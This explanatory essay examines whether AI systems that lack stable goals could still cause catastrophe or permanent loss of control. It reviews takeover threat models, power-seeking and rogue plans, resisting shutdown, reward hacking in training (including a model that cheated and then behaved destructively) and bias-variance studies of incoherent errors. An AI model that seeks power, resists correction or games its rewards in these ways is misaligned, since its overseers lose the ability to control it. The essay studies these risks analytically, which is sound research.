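# Can highly capable but incoherent AI systems cause a catastrophe?

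## What does it mean for a capable AI system to be incoherent?

The best-known argument for expecting an AI catastrophe describes a highly capable system that steadily pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. Many current AI systems are less consistent. They write software, look things up and handle customers' requests, often very well, yet the same system may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, or obey a rule in one conversation and break it in another. Researchers call this behaviour incoherent, but they use the word for several different things, and a system can be incoherent in one sense and coherent in another.

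### Models, instances and agents

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on large language models. A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. The developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. The weights then usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

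A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. An instance's context consists of the standing instructions from whoever deployed it (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any files, and the results of its earlier actions. The only information an instance has is its context and what training left in the model's weights. Two instances of the same model can therefore start out identical and, a few hours later, have very different contexts and do very different things.

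Copying an AI system can mean copying the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the whole conversation as well. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives this choice as one reason why nobody has settled what counts as the same AI. Some instances last for one small job and others for a long project. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity that belongs to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. An essay on his view, *are llms persisting interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains one cart to the shopper even though computers in several parts of the world keep it going.

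An AI system's coherence can depend on whether one means the model or a single instance of it. An instance may behave consistently from the first message to the last while the model behaves inconsistently across instances. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes a language model as able to role-play a distribution of characters at once, with no single fixed character behind them. If that is right, different contexts should bring out different characters, so instances of the same model should differ.

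An agent is a model that acts through tools. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to search the web, run a program or change a database record. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, then the model runs again, and this repeats until the task ends. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks including simulated customer service for an airline, where an agent can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. In real use, a mistake by such an agent can mean that money is wrongly refunded or a passenger loses a seat.

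### Why the same model acts differently on another try

A language model can answer the same request differently partly because its software deliberately adds randomness. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Each token then joins the context for the next one, so an early difference can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but in practice they often do not.

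The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chips add. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected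 the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

That fix helps only when requests are identical, which is rare in real use. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent five rewordings of every task, similar to changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Models differed substantially in how much the wording affected their success. Oddly, most coped well with technical failures, such as a tool timing out.

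The same researchers also ran every task five times under the same conditions, with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. For each task they took the share of successful runs, *p*, and computed (2*p* − 1)² as a measure of consistency. The result is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time; an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five gets only 0.36. Average consistency across tasks was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The tests cover 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, which the researchers acknowledge is a narrow range of what agents do. Still,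 consistency on these tasks improved little over two years in which ability rose rapidly, which is a good reason to treat the two as separate quantities.

### Four things that people call coherence

Goal coherence is how far a system's behaviour in different situations serves one consistent set of aims. A stable optimizer is a highly coherent system that pursues the same goal across situations and over time, choosing its actions to bring that goal about. The standard argument is about a system of this kind. Language models do not start out as stable optimizers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes a model before reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) as a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next by a rule, as the weather does, without steering toward a goal. Developers have to train it both to act as an optimizer and to pursue the aims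 they intend, and it is unclear which of these two results will prove more robust.

Goal coherence is also hard to observe. *How to Count AIs* points out that nobody can yet read a system's aims off its weights, so people have to infer them from behaviour. But behaviour can mislead. A doctor who prescribes a drug to one patient and refuses it to the next may have the same aim in both cases. A model that grants a request in one context and refuses it in another may have one complicated aim, or none. A system that behaves the same way in every test may have been tested only in situations where several different aims call for the same act.

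Execution coherence is how reliably a system carries one plan through a long task without abandoning or undermining it. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI with a sound goal, running a nuclear power plant, that "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a reply to their work on the forum LessWrong, describes a more ordinary failure that its author regularly sees. A coding agent receives a description of a feature and, much later in the same context, builds something that does not solve the problem. The post offers the conjecture that the early information loses its influence as thousands of further tokens accumulate. It proposes testing this by putting the relevant information back into the context just before the decisive step and seeing whether the agent then acts correctly.

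An instance of a model can have execution coherence even if the model lacks goal coherence. For example, it could work for a whole day on a plan that no other instance would have adopted, and that it would not have adopted itself if its context had begun differently.

Whether a system makes the same errors on every attempt is a separate matter. Hägele and colleagues measure it with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from the same mistake each time. Their starting point is a standard identity in statistics:

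error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10:

- A model that answers 13, 13, 13 and 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.
- A model that answers 7, 13, 7 and 13 is right on average and has a variance of 9. Its error-incoherence is 1, although its average squared error is the same as the first model's.
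- A model that answers 10, 16, 10 and 16 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 9, and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers use a version of the formula that suits probabilities and usually draw at least 30 answers to each question.

Much of the recent dispute about incoherent AI is over whether this ratio rises as models become stronger, but the ratio has limits. It does not measure how often a model errs, so a model that makes one random mistake in a million attempts scores close to 1. A low score is also not evidence of a wrong goal, since a model that misreads the same kind of diagram every time scores low because of its large bias, even though its goal is not bad. Finally, the ratio can be calculated only when there is a right answer to compare with. Exam questions and software tests have one, but open-ended goals mostly do not, as Hägele and colleagues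 concede.

People also call a system incoherent when its parts work against each other. Suppose one instance of a model rewrites a program every day to make it faster, and another, instructed to keep everything as it was, restores the old version every night. Both carry out their plans without error, but together they achieve nothing. Two instances with unrelated aims may never get in each other's way, however, if they work on unrelated things.

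An ordinary company can have some of these kinds of coherence and lack others. Take a construction firm that builds good bridges. Its execution coherence is high, because it can carry a five-year project from the first survey to opening day. But its aims are inconsistent. It takes a loss on one bridge to please a mayor, maximizes profit on the next, and turns down a third because the founder dislikes the client. Its parts also work against each other, since its sales staff promise dates that its engineers cannot meet. And it underestimates the cost of foundations by about a fifth every time, which is a systematic error rather than a random one. Two observers could disagree about whether the firm is coherent and both be right, because they could have different kinds of coherence in mind. The firm still builds bridges despite its incoherence, and that incoherence would not make a collapse any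 less dangerous to the people on the bridge.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an AI agent can also be consistent, robust to rewording and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches its success rate) while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intended.

### Catastrophe and loss of control

Catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of vital systems, such as electricity, food or medical care. Much of the serious harm AI has already done falls far short of this. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give the tragic example of pedestrians killed by self-driving cars. They think AI systems would probably need much more power to affect the world before they could cause a catastrophe. The systems would not have to seek that power themselves, because people may give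 it to them, as a military might give them control of its drones.

Bales and colleagues define catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Their definition therefore includes permanent loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct, replace or switch off the AI systems that run their affairs, and never regain the ability to do so. This extreme case is better treated separately. If AI agents brought down a continent's power grid for a year, a great many people might die, but the survivors might still be fully in charge of their machines. People could also lose control permanently without mass death, at least at first. The two outcomes may also require different kinds of coherence. Errors made in a single afternoon can bring down a grid, whereas permanent loss of control seems to require something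 that continually prevents people from regaining it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss-of-control scenarios real, although that time was "lengthening rapidly", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. This finding concerns execution coherence. How long an agent can keep a task going is weak evidence of whether its many instances share an aim.

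The standard argument for catastrophic risk assumes AI systems with goals and the ability to pursue them, and Bales and colleagues observe that this assumption may deserve further scrutiny. If only a lasting goal could lead to a catastrophe, evidence that AI systems lack goal coherence would be good news, and evidence that their errors are random would matter only so far as it bears on their goals. But some failures need no lasting goal. A lapse, which is a harmful error or breach of instructions that serves no lasting goal, needs no optimizer at all, even when the same fault occurs in thousands of instances at once. An instance that follows a harmful plan for six hours needs execution coherence for those six hours and nothing that outlasts the context. It is still unclear how much damage such failures could do, and whether it could reach the scale of a catastrophe or even a permanent loss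 of control.

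## Which steps of the standard risk argument need a stable goal?

The standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI has no official text. Its defenders have made it for some twenty years in books, papers and blog posts, and the premises vary. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote down the version she knew from many conversations with people who work on AI risk, so that she could look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. Her version is about superhuman systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and it has three steps:

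1. Any superhuman AI system that people build is likely to be goal-directed, which means that it acts so as to bring about certain outcomes.
2. The outcomes that such systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. Systems with such aims will be able to take control of the future away from people, so the future will very likely be bad.

### How much coherence each step assumes

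Grace gives three reasons to expect goal-directed systems. People will pay for them, because a customer could give such a system an objective and leave the planning to it. Training may produce them even if developers do not intend it. Some theoretical arguments, called coherence arguments, may imply that a system with a slight tendency to pursue goals will develop a stronger one.

People call very different machines goal-directed. A thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a smarter one could also open and close the windows. A far more capable system with the same aim might rebuild the house, pay for research and found a mining empire. Only this last system is frightening, because it takes every worthwhile opportunity to get its outcome, including ones that nobody foresaw. The rest of the argument depends on a system of this kind, which is called a stable optimizer.

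Grace doubts that buyers will want an AI with a stable goal. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unexpected ways. She imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more of an optimizer.

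The claim that the goals will be bad rests largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final aim. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy computing power. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but both projects take energy, so the two people are rivals if energy is scarce. On this reasoning, a goal that is harmless in itself could still put an AI system in conflict with everyone else.

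The reasoning works only for goals that last. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess should not spend that time earning money to invest in better chess. Power gathered now is useful later, so gathering it is worthwhile only for a system that will still exist and have the same goal then. An instance that will finish its job in an hour, and whose successors will have other jobs, gains little by hoarding computing power for next year. This step therefore requires the most demanding kind of goal coherence, which holds over time as well as across situations.

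Bales and colleagues describe two ways training could produce a wrong goal. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward the wrong thing. One system was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, so it steered in circles to collect them and never won the race. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the system learns an aim that matches it only in the training situations. Another system learned to collect shields, which protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. That system failed by being too consistent, since it kept the same aim where it should have dropped it.

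Even a lasting goal may not lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several aims might likewise hold back from seizing power. This is a good objection to the standard argument, but it is less reassuring about an inconsistent system, whose scruples may vary with the context as much as its ambitions do.

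Coherence might make a system safer. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that real general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They conclude that a highly intelligent system would seek rational and ethical coherence and might give up an arbitrary goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way, so it is unclear why AI systems should be different.

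How much coherence a takeover requires depends on how it happens. Grace distinguishes rapid destruction from a gradual gathering of money and influence. The gradual route needs an aim that lasts for years and plans that survive many setbacks. Grace thinks it would be slow even then, because an AI system's earnings would normally go to its owner. Rapid destruction needs an aim that lasts only as long as the attack. Bales and colleagues add that AI systems might prevail by sheer number if the copies cooperated. Cooperation requires either a common aim or a bargain between copies with different aims. If people simply hand over power, the systems need no coherence to receive it.

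Error-incoherence does not appear in any of the three steps, and random mistakes would matter only if they ruined the system's plans.

### Must a rational agent maximize something?

The coherence arguments are the most theoretical reason for expecting stable optimizers, and for years they carried much of the weight. They start from the idea of a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

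expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

An action with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 6. An agent that maximizes expected utility would choose it over a certain outcome worth 5.

The argument is that an agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility will eventually throw away things it values. Suppose an agent prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $10 for each improvement. It starts with A. A dealer trades it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $10 each time. The agent now has the flat it started with and is $30 poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument continues that highly capable AI systems will avoid such trades, so they will behave as expected utility maximizers, which are a kind of goal-driven agent.

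Adam Bales and colleagues report that Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have disputed the link between avoiding exploitation and maximizing expected utility. Much of the dispute concerns a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent always prefers the option with higher expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't cover exploitation, so the link also depends on showing that an agent that violates any of the conditions is open to a money pump. This is hardest to show for completeness, which requires that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

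Many ordinary preferences are not like that. A woman choosing between a flat in the city and a flat by the sea may prefer neither. If she were exactly indifferent, a $100 discount on the city flat would make her prefer it, but very likely she would still have no preference. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the city flat the same number as the sea flat both with and without the discount, although she prefers having the discount.

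A dealer could try to exploit her by offering to swap her discounted city flat for the sea flat, and then the sea flat for the city flat at full price. If she accepts both offers, she ends up $100 worse off. But she can protect herself with a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. The rule makes her refuse the second swap, which doesn't go against her preferences because she never preferred the city flat to the sea flat. If she knows what offers are coming and can think ahead, the rule will never make her act against a preference. She can therefore avoid being exploited by the dealer without maximizing anything.

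This example shows that the argument is logically invalid, because it describes an agent that has no utility function and that nobody can exploit. It is weak evidence about the AI systems that companies will build, which might have complete preferences for other reasons. A reader of the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* objected that the case against completeness needs to be more compelling, and that there may be other ways to reach the same conclusion.

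Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that very little would follow even if an AI system did maximize expected utility, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that lies twitching on the ground. Its behaviour fits a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else. So calling a system a utility maximizer does not, by itself, tell us whether it will gather resources.

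Grace accepts that no behaviour is logically excluded, but she thinks this is the wrong test because a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also thinks the system's internal workings matter. For example, an assistant might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accept an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then take $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. Some strange utility function would make these choices consistent. But if the assistant prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, and merely weighs these preferences inconsistently, there is a reason to correct it.

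Grace names three ways such a correction could happen: the agent could reform its own preferences, the people or processes that make it could reform them, or more coherent agents could outcompete less coherent ones. She expects that reform would usually make an agent better at getting roughly what it already wanted. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting something unrelated. It will also waste less, so on balance she thinks pressure toward coherence is pressure toward goal-directed behaviour.

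Grace notes that this pressure has limits, since hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. In her 2022 piece she adds that a clumsy correction can leave an agent as confused as before. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict and decides that oranges and pears are equally valuable, its preferences are still circular. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure on any particular system is, or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. Grace's reply may also not address Shah's argument, because a commenter who is evidently Shah says, under the copy that AI Impacts shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he meant something different.

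Of the three ways, training and competition matter most for language models. An instance that notices a conflict in its own preferences can usually resolve it only for itself, because the model's weights are fixed and the context ends with the job. A company that trains a coding agent to finish week-long projects is selecting for execution coherence, since the agent has to pursue the same goal on Friday as it did on Monday. That selection doesn't require an instance that repairs tax software and one that writes film scripts to share an aim, though they might come to share one as a side effect.

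### What a rogue plan requires

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches the question from the other side and asks what must be true of an AI system before it would go rogue, by which he means seeking and keeping power in ways that nobody intended. In the central case he has these conditions:

- The system can search for plans, choose among them by some criteria, and carry them out.
- Planning of this sort actually drives its behaviour on the occasion. A language model can write a decent business plan without having planned its own words with an eye to their consequences.
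- It has adequate execution coherence, enough to see the plan through.
- The plans it considers include a rogue one, so it must understand enough about the world to see how it could gain power.
- It cares, at least a little, about bringing about some outcome in the world.
- It cares over a long enough time for it to gain the power and then use it.
- All things considered, the rogue plan looks better to it than the best alternative.

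None of these conditions includes a lifelong goal. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume a consistent utility function. The system need not value the outcome for its own sake, because power can also help it achieve an aim that it values only as a means to something else. Humans often fail the condition on execution coherence. Carlsmith's example is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't go.

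He illustrates the last condition with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her job. One could add that she need not want the money for long. If she started wanting it on Monday, stole it on Thursday and regretted it by the weekend, the company would still have lost its money.

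The time condition brings back the need for something like a stable goal. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into other computers for extra processing power, but it would not have time. Carlsmith expects that the worst kinds of rogue behaviour, those that aim at large amounts of power, need "a decent amount of patience", and the agents he has in mind by default pursue objectives for more than a month. How long a rogue system must stay coherent therefore depends on its target. An afternoon may be enough to steal a password or delete a database, but seizing and holding a government would take far longer.

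Carlsmith thinks that the AI agents of his day already meet several of these conditions in a weak form, including execution coherence. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue plans and care about outcomes over a long enough time. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour going rogue. In traditional versions of the argument they easily do, because one system is so far ahead of everybody else that it can hardly fail. A weaker system has to weigh the consequences of failure, as the employee does.

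If humanity loses control to many systems rather than one, Carlsmith adds a requirement. The systems must either coordinate, which takes a shared aim or a deal that suits each of them, or go rogue separately within a period too short for people to deal with them one by one. Copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, but he warns that they may not, because each copy might want power only for itself, as clones of a selfish person would.

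### An argument without the single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argues for dropping the assumption of a single goal. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, so he has both experience with how models behave and a commercial interest in them. He thinks people have mistaken the standard argument, a vague story about incentives, for a proof. It has a hidden assumption, he writes, that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found instead that a model picks up many humanlike characters from the text it learns to predict, and that further training mostly selects among these characters rather than installing a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from its goal alone. If Amodei is right, instrumental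 convergence is a much weaker argument, because it depends on systems that reason freely from ends to means.

He still thinks that catastrophe is possible. Models develop strange, unwanted behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be focused and persistent, and some will be destructive, first on a small scale and perhaps eventually on a scale that threatens humanity. He worries about the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability", and thinks we don't need to predict exactly how it would go wrong.

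In one of Amodei's examples, a model concludes that it is inside a video game and that the goal is to defeat all the other players, which would mean exterminating humanity. This model need not have unusual values. It has a false belief about where it is, which might last only for a single context. In another example, a model takes moral ideas from its reading to an extreme and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals and have driven species to extinction. That kind of idea could come from training and so appear in many instances at once. Amodei describes both as odd states of mind that lead to coherent, destructive behaviour, rather than as power-seeking in the usual sense.

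Coherence here must mean execution coherence, since the system needs to keep its odd idea only for as long as the destruction takes. Amodei expects this coherence to grow because models need it for longer tasks. He does not estimate how long a model would have to persist, which is an important gap.

Some strange behaviours are persistent and some are destructive, but it doesn't follow that many are both. Suppose, for illustration, that one strange behaviour in a thousand is persistent and one in a thousand is destructive. If the two traits are independent, one in a million has both. If the same causes produce both traits, as in a paranoid character that is hostile and never gives up, the figure could be close to one in a thousand.

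In an experiment Amodei describes, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in real production environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards began to behave destructively in other ways, apparently because it had come to see itself as a bad person. When Anthropic changed the instructions to invite cheating, the wider bad behaviour stopped. So one cause can produce several bad traits together, which favours the higher figure. But the experiment does not show that the resulting character would stick with a destructive plan for weeks.

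Amodei also answers people who expect AI systems to keep one another in check, as rival human groups do. He argues that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in the same way at the same time, and that many systems may even be based on a handful of underlying models. In his version, many systems could therefore do the same harmful thing because they share a flaw, rather than because power serves all their goals, as in the standard argument.

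### What has to replace the stable goal

If AI systems do not have stable goals, the standard argument loses more than its opening step. The goal explained why systems built for different purposes would converge on the same dangerous behaviour. It also explained why a system would keep trying after a setback, and how it would come to have dangerous powers that nobody had given it. What survives is the weaker thought that highly capable systems which people cannot reliably control might do enormous damage. To make an argument out of this, one needs premises of a different kind:

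1. Harmful acts by AI systems, whether they come from plans or from plain errors, will be frequent enough that some happen in dangerous places despite testing and supervision.
2. People will have given the systems enough access to do great damage, or an instance could gain that access within a single job.
3. Either one instance can do catastrophic harm before anyone stops it, or the failures of many instances will add up. For them to add up, the instances need a shared cause, a way of passing on a harmful aim, or a common dependence on the same careless work.
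4. The damage will outlast the behaviour that caused it, because nobody can repair it in time.

Lapses and short episodes of goal pursuit don't require a lasting goal, so evidence against goal coherence does little to weaken a risk argument based on either. Evidence that agents cannot finish long tasks would weaken the argument based on episodes, because most of Carlsmith's conditions still apply to them, but it would do little to weaken the argument based on lapses.

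These premises are also easier to check than the ones they replace. Companies can measure and partly control how often agents break their instructions and what a given agent has permission to do. The standard argument relied instead on general reasoning about what any sufficiently capable agent would want. Its great attraction was that it would apply to systems nobody had built yet, but it left little to test on existing systems.

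A permanent loss of control is hard to derive from the new premises, because something would have to keep defeating people's attempts to regain control. In the standard argument, this is the stable optimizer, which resists correction because correction would interfere with its goal. Without it, one would need a separate argument that later instances keep adopting the same aim, that people have come to depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off, or that the initial damage left people too weak to try.

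## Do the errors of stronger models become more random?

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In the standard argument, by contrast, more intelligent systems pursue their aims more consistently. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures, he wrote, yet their objectives change and they often sabotage themselves. He saw a similar lack of coherence in language models. When one misbehaved, it did something badly thought out, almost never because it had some other clear goal, and a small change in the wording of the request or in the random sampling could make it do something else.

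He also had a theoretical reason. Pursuing only one well-defined goal severely restricts a system's behaviour, and he expected this restriction to become harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex.

### A survey of fourteen people

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew to help test the idea. All of them had a PhD or were working toward one, and most had research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organizations. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and he asked nobody to rank both qualities.

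The raters tended to rate more intelligent entities as less coherent, whether they were comparing living creatures, organizations or machine learning models. They also rated machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures they judged similarly intelligent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence varied widely. The trend was larger than the statistical error, but Sohl-Dickstein warned that so much disagreement should make people suspicious of what the survey measured. Part of the problem is that the question combined three things: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone who raises two children, runs a bakery and sings in a choir fits a single goal badly but may not be undermining herself.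 A rater who thought mainly of the single goal would rank a sea anemone far above her, while a rater who thought of self-sabotage might not. The raters may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, and that people might understand less of what crows do.

Even if the raters were right, a less coherent system could still be more effective. He proposed that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 5. A successor with a capability of 100 that applies only a fifth of it coherently has an effective capability of 20, so it is less coherent but four times as effective.

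He concluded that building very intelligent machines was unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal. The impressions of 11 raters are weak support for this, and he called the survey a pilot. A footnote in the same post was more useful because it restated the theory in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure on real models.

### Two models that fail equally often

Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured this in a January 2026 paper. Their main metric was error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error.

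Two hypothetical models each attempt 100 tasks many times. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the ideal score on every task is 1.

- Model A always fails the same 10 tasks and always succeeds on the other 90. On each of the 10, its average score is 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. Its error over all the tasks is 10%, and its error-incoherence is 0.
- Model B fails every task 10% of the time. Its average score on each task is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its error is also 10%, and its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

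Repetition helps only model B. Suppose each model attempts a task three times and the majority decides. Model B now fails only if at least two attempts fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. Model A still fails the same 10 tasks, because all three of its attempts go wrong together. (The figure for B assumes that its attempts are independent.)

A can still be the better choice if someone can find out which 10 tasks it fails, because they can give those tasks to a person and rely on A for the rest. B doesn't fail on a fixed set of tasks, so it is the better choice only where the work is easy to repeat and someone can compare the results before they take effect.

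The example also exposes an odd feature of the measure. If a model succeeds on a pass-or-fail task with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to an error of 1 − *p*, so

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

On a single task of this kind, error-incoherence is the success rate. Over many tasks, it is the average success rate, weighted toward the tasks the model fails most. So a score of 0.3 means the typical failure occurs on a task the model would get right about three times in ten.

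### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The main tasks were:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, and MMLU covers general knowledge.
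- **Programming.** In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix 500 real faults in software, and automatic tests check each repair.
- **Safety questions.** These ask a model what it would do or want, for example if people were about to disconnect it. The researchers used them both with fixed options and in an open-ended form.

They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they sampled three answers with each of 10 different sets of example questions in the context, so the variance reflects changes in context as well as chance. In the main tests, the Anthropic and OpenAI models could give a probability for every option, so they could express doubt instead of picking one answer at random.

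The researchers then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions the agent took. In the Qwen3 family, the rise was almost the same at every size, although the larger models answered more questions correctly. The open-ended safety questions have no single right answer, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. This variation also generally grew with longer reasoning. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

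Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern.

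A link between longer reasoning and more random errors doesn't show that the reasoning causes them. A chemistry question that takes little reasoning might have only one or two plausible answers among its four options, while a question that takes more might let a model justify any of them. The extra randomness would then come from the questions, whichever model answered them. Causation might also run the other way, if a model that becomes confused then reasons for longer. Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism, but they suggest that small deviations accumulate over a sequence of steps unless something corrects them. That is plausible for an agent that edits files for an hour and builds each edit on the last.

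### Mixed results for model size

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so model size bears on it more directly than reasoning length does. Hägele and colleagues found no single trend with size. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 family did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

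Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on some hard questions, and a larger model has 0.10 and 0.12. The total error falls from 0.50 to 0.22, but error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to about 0.55. Roughly this happened on the hardest questions, where variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew.

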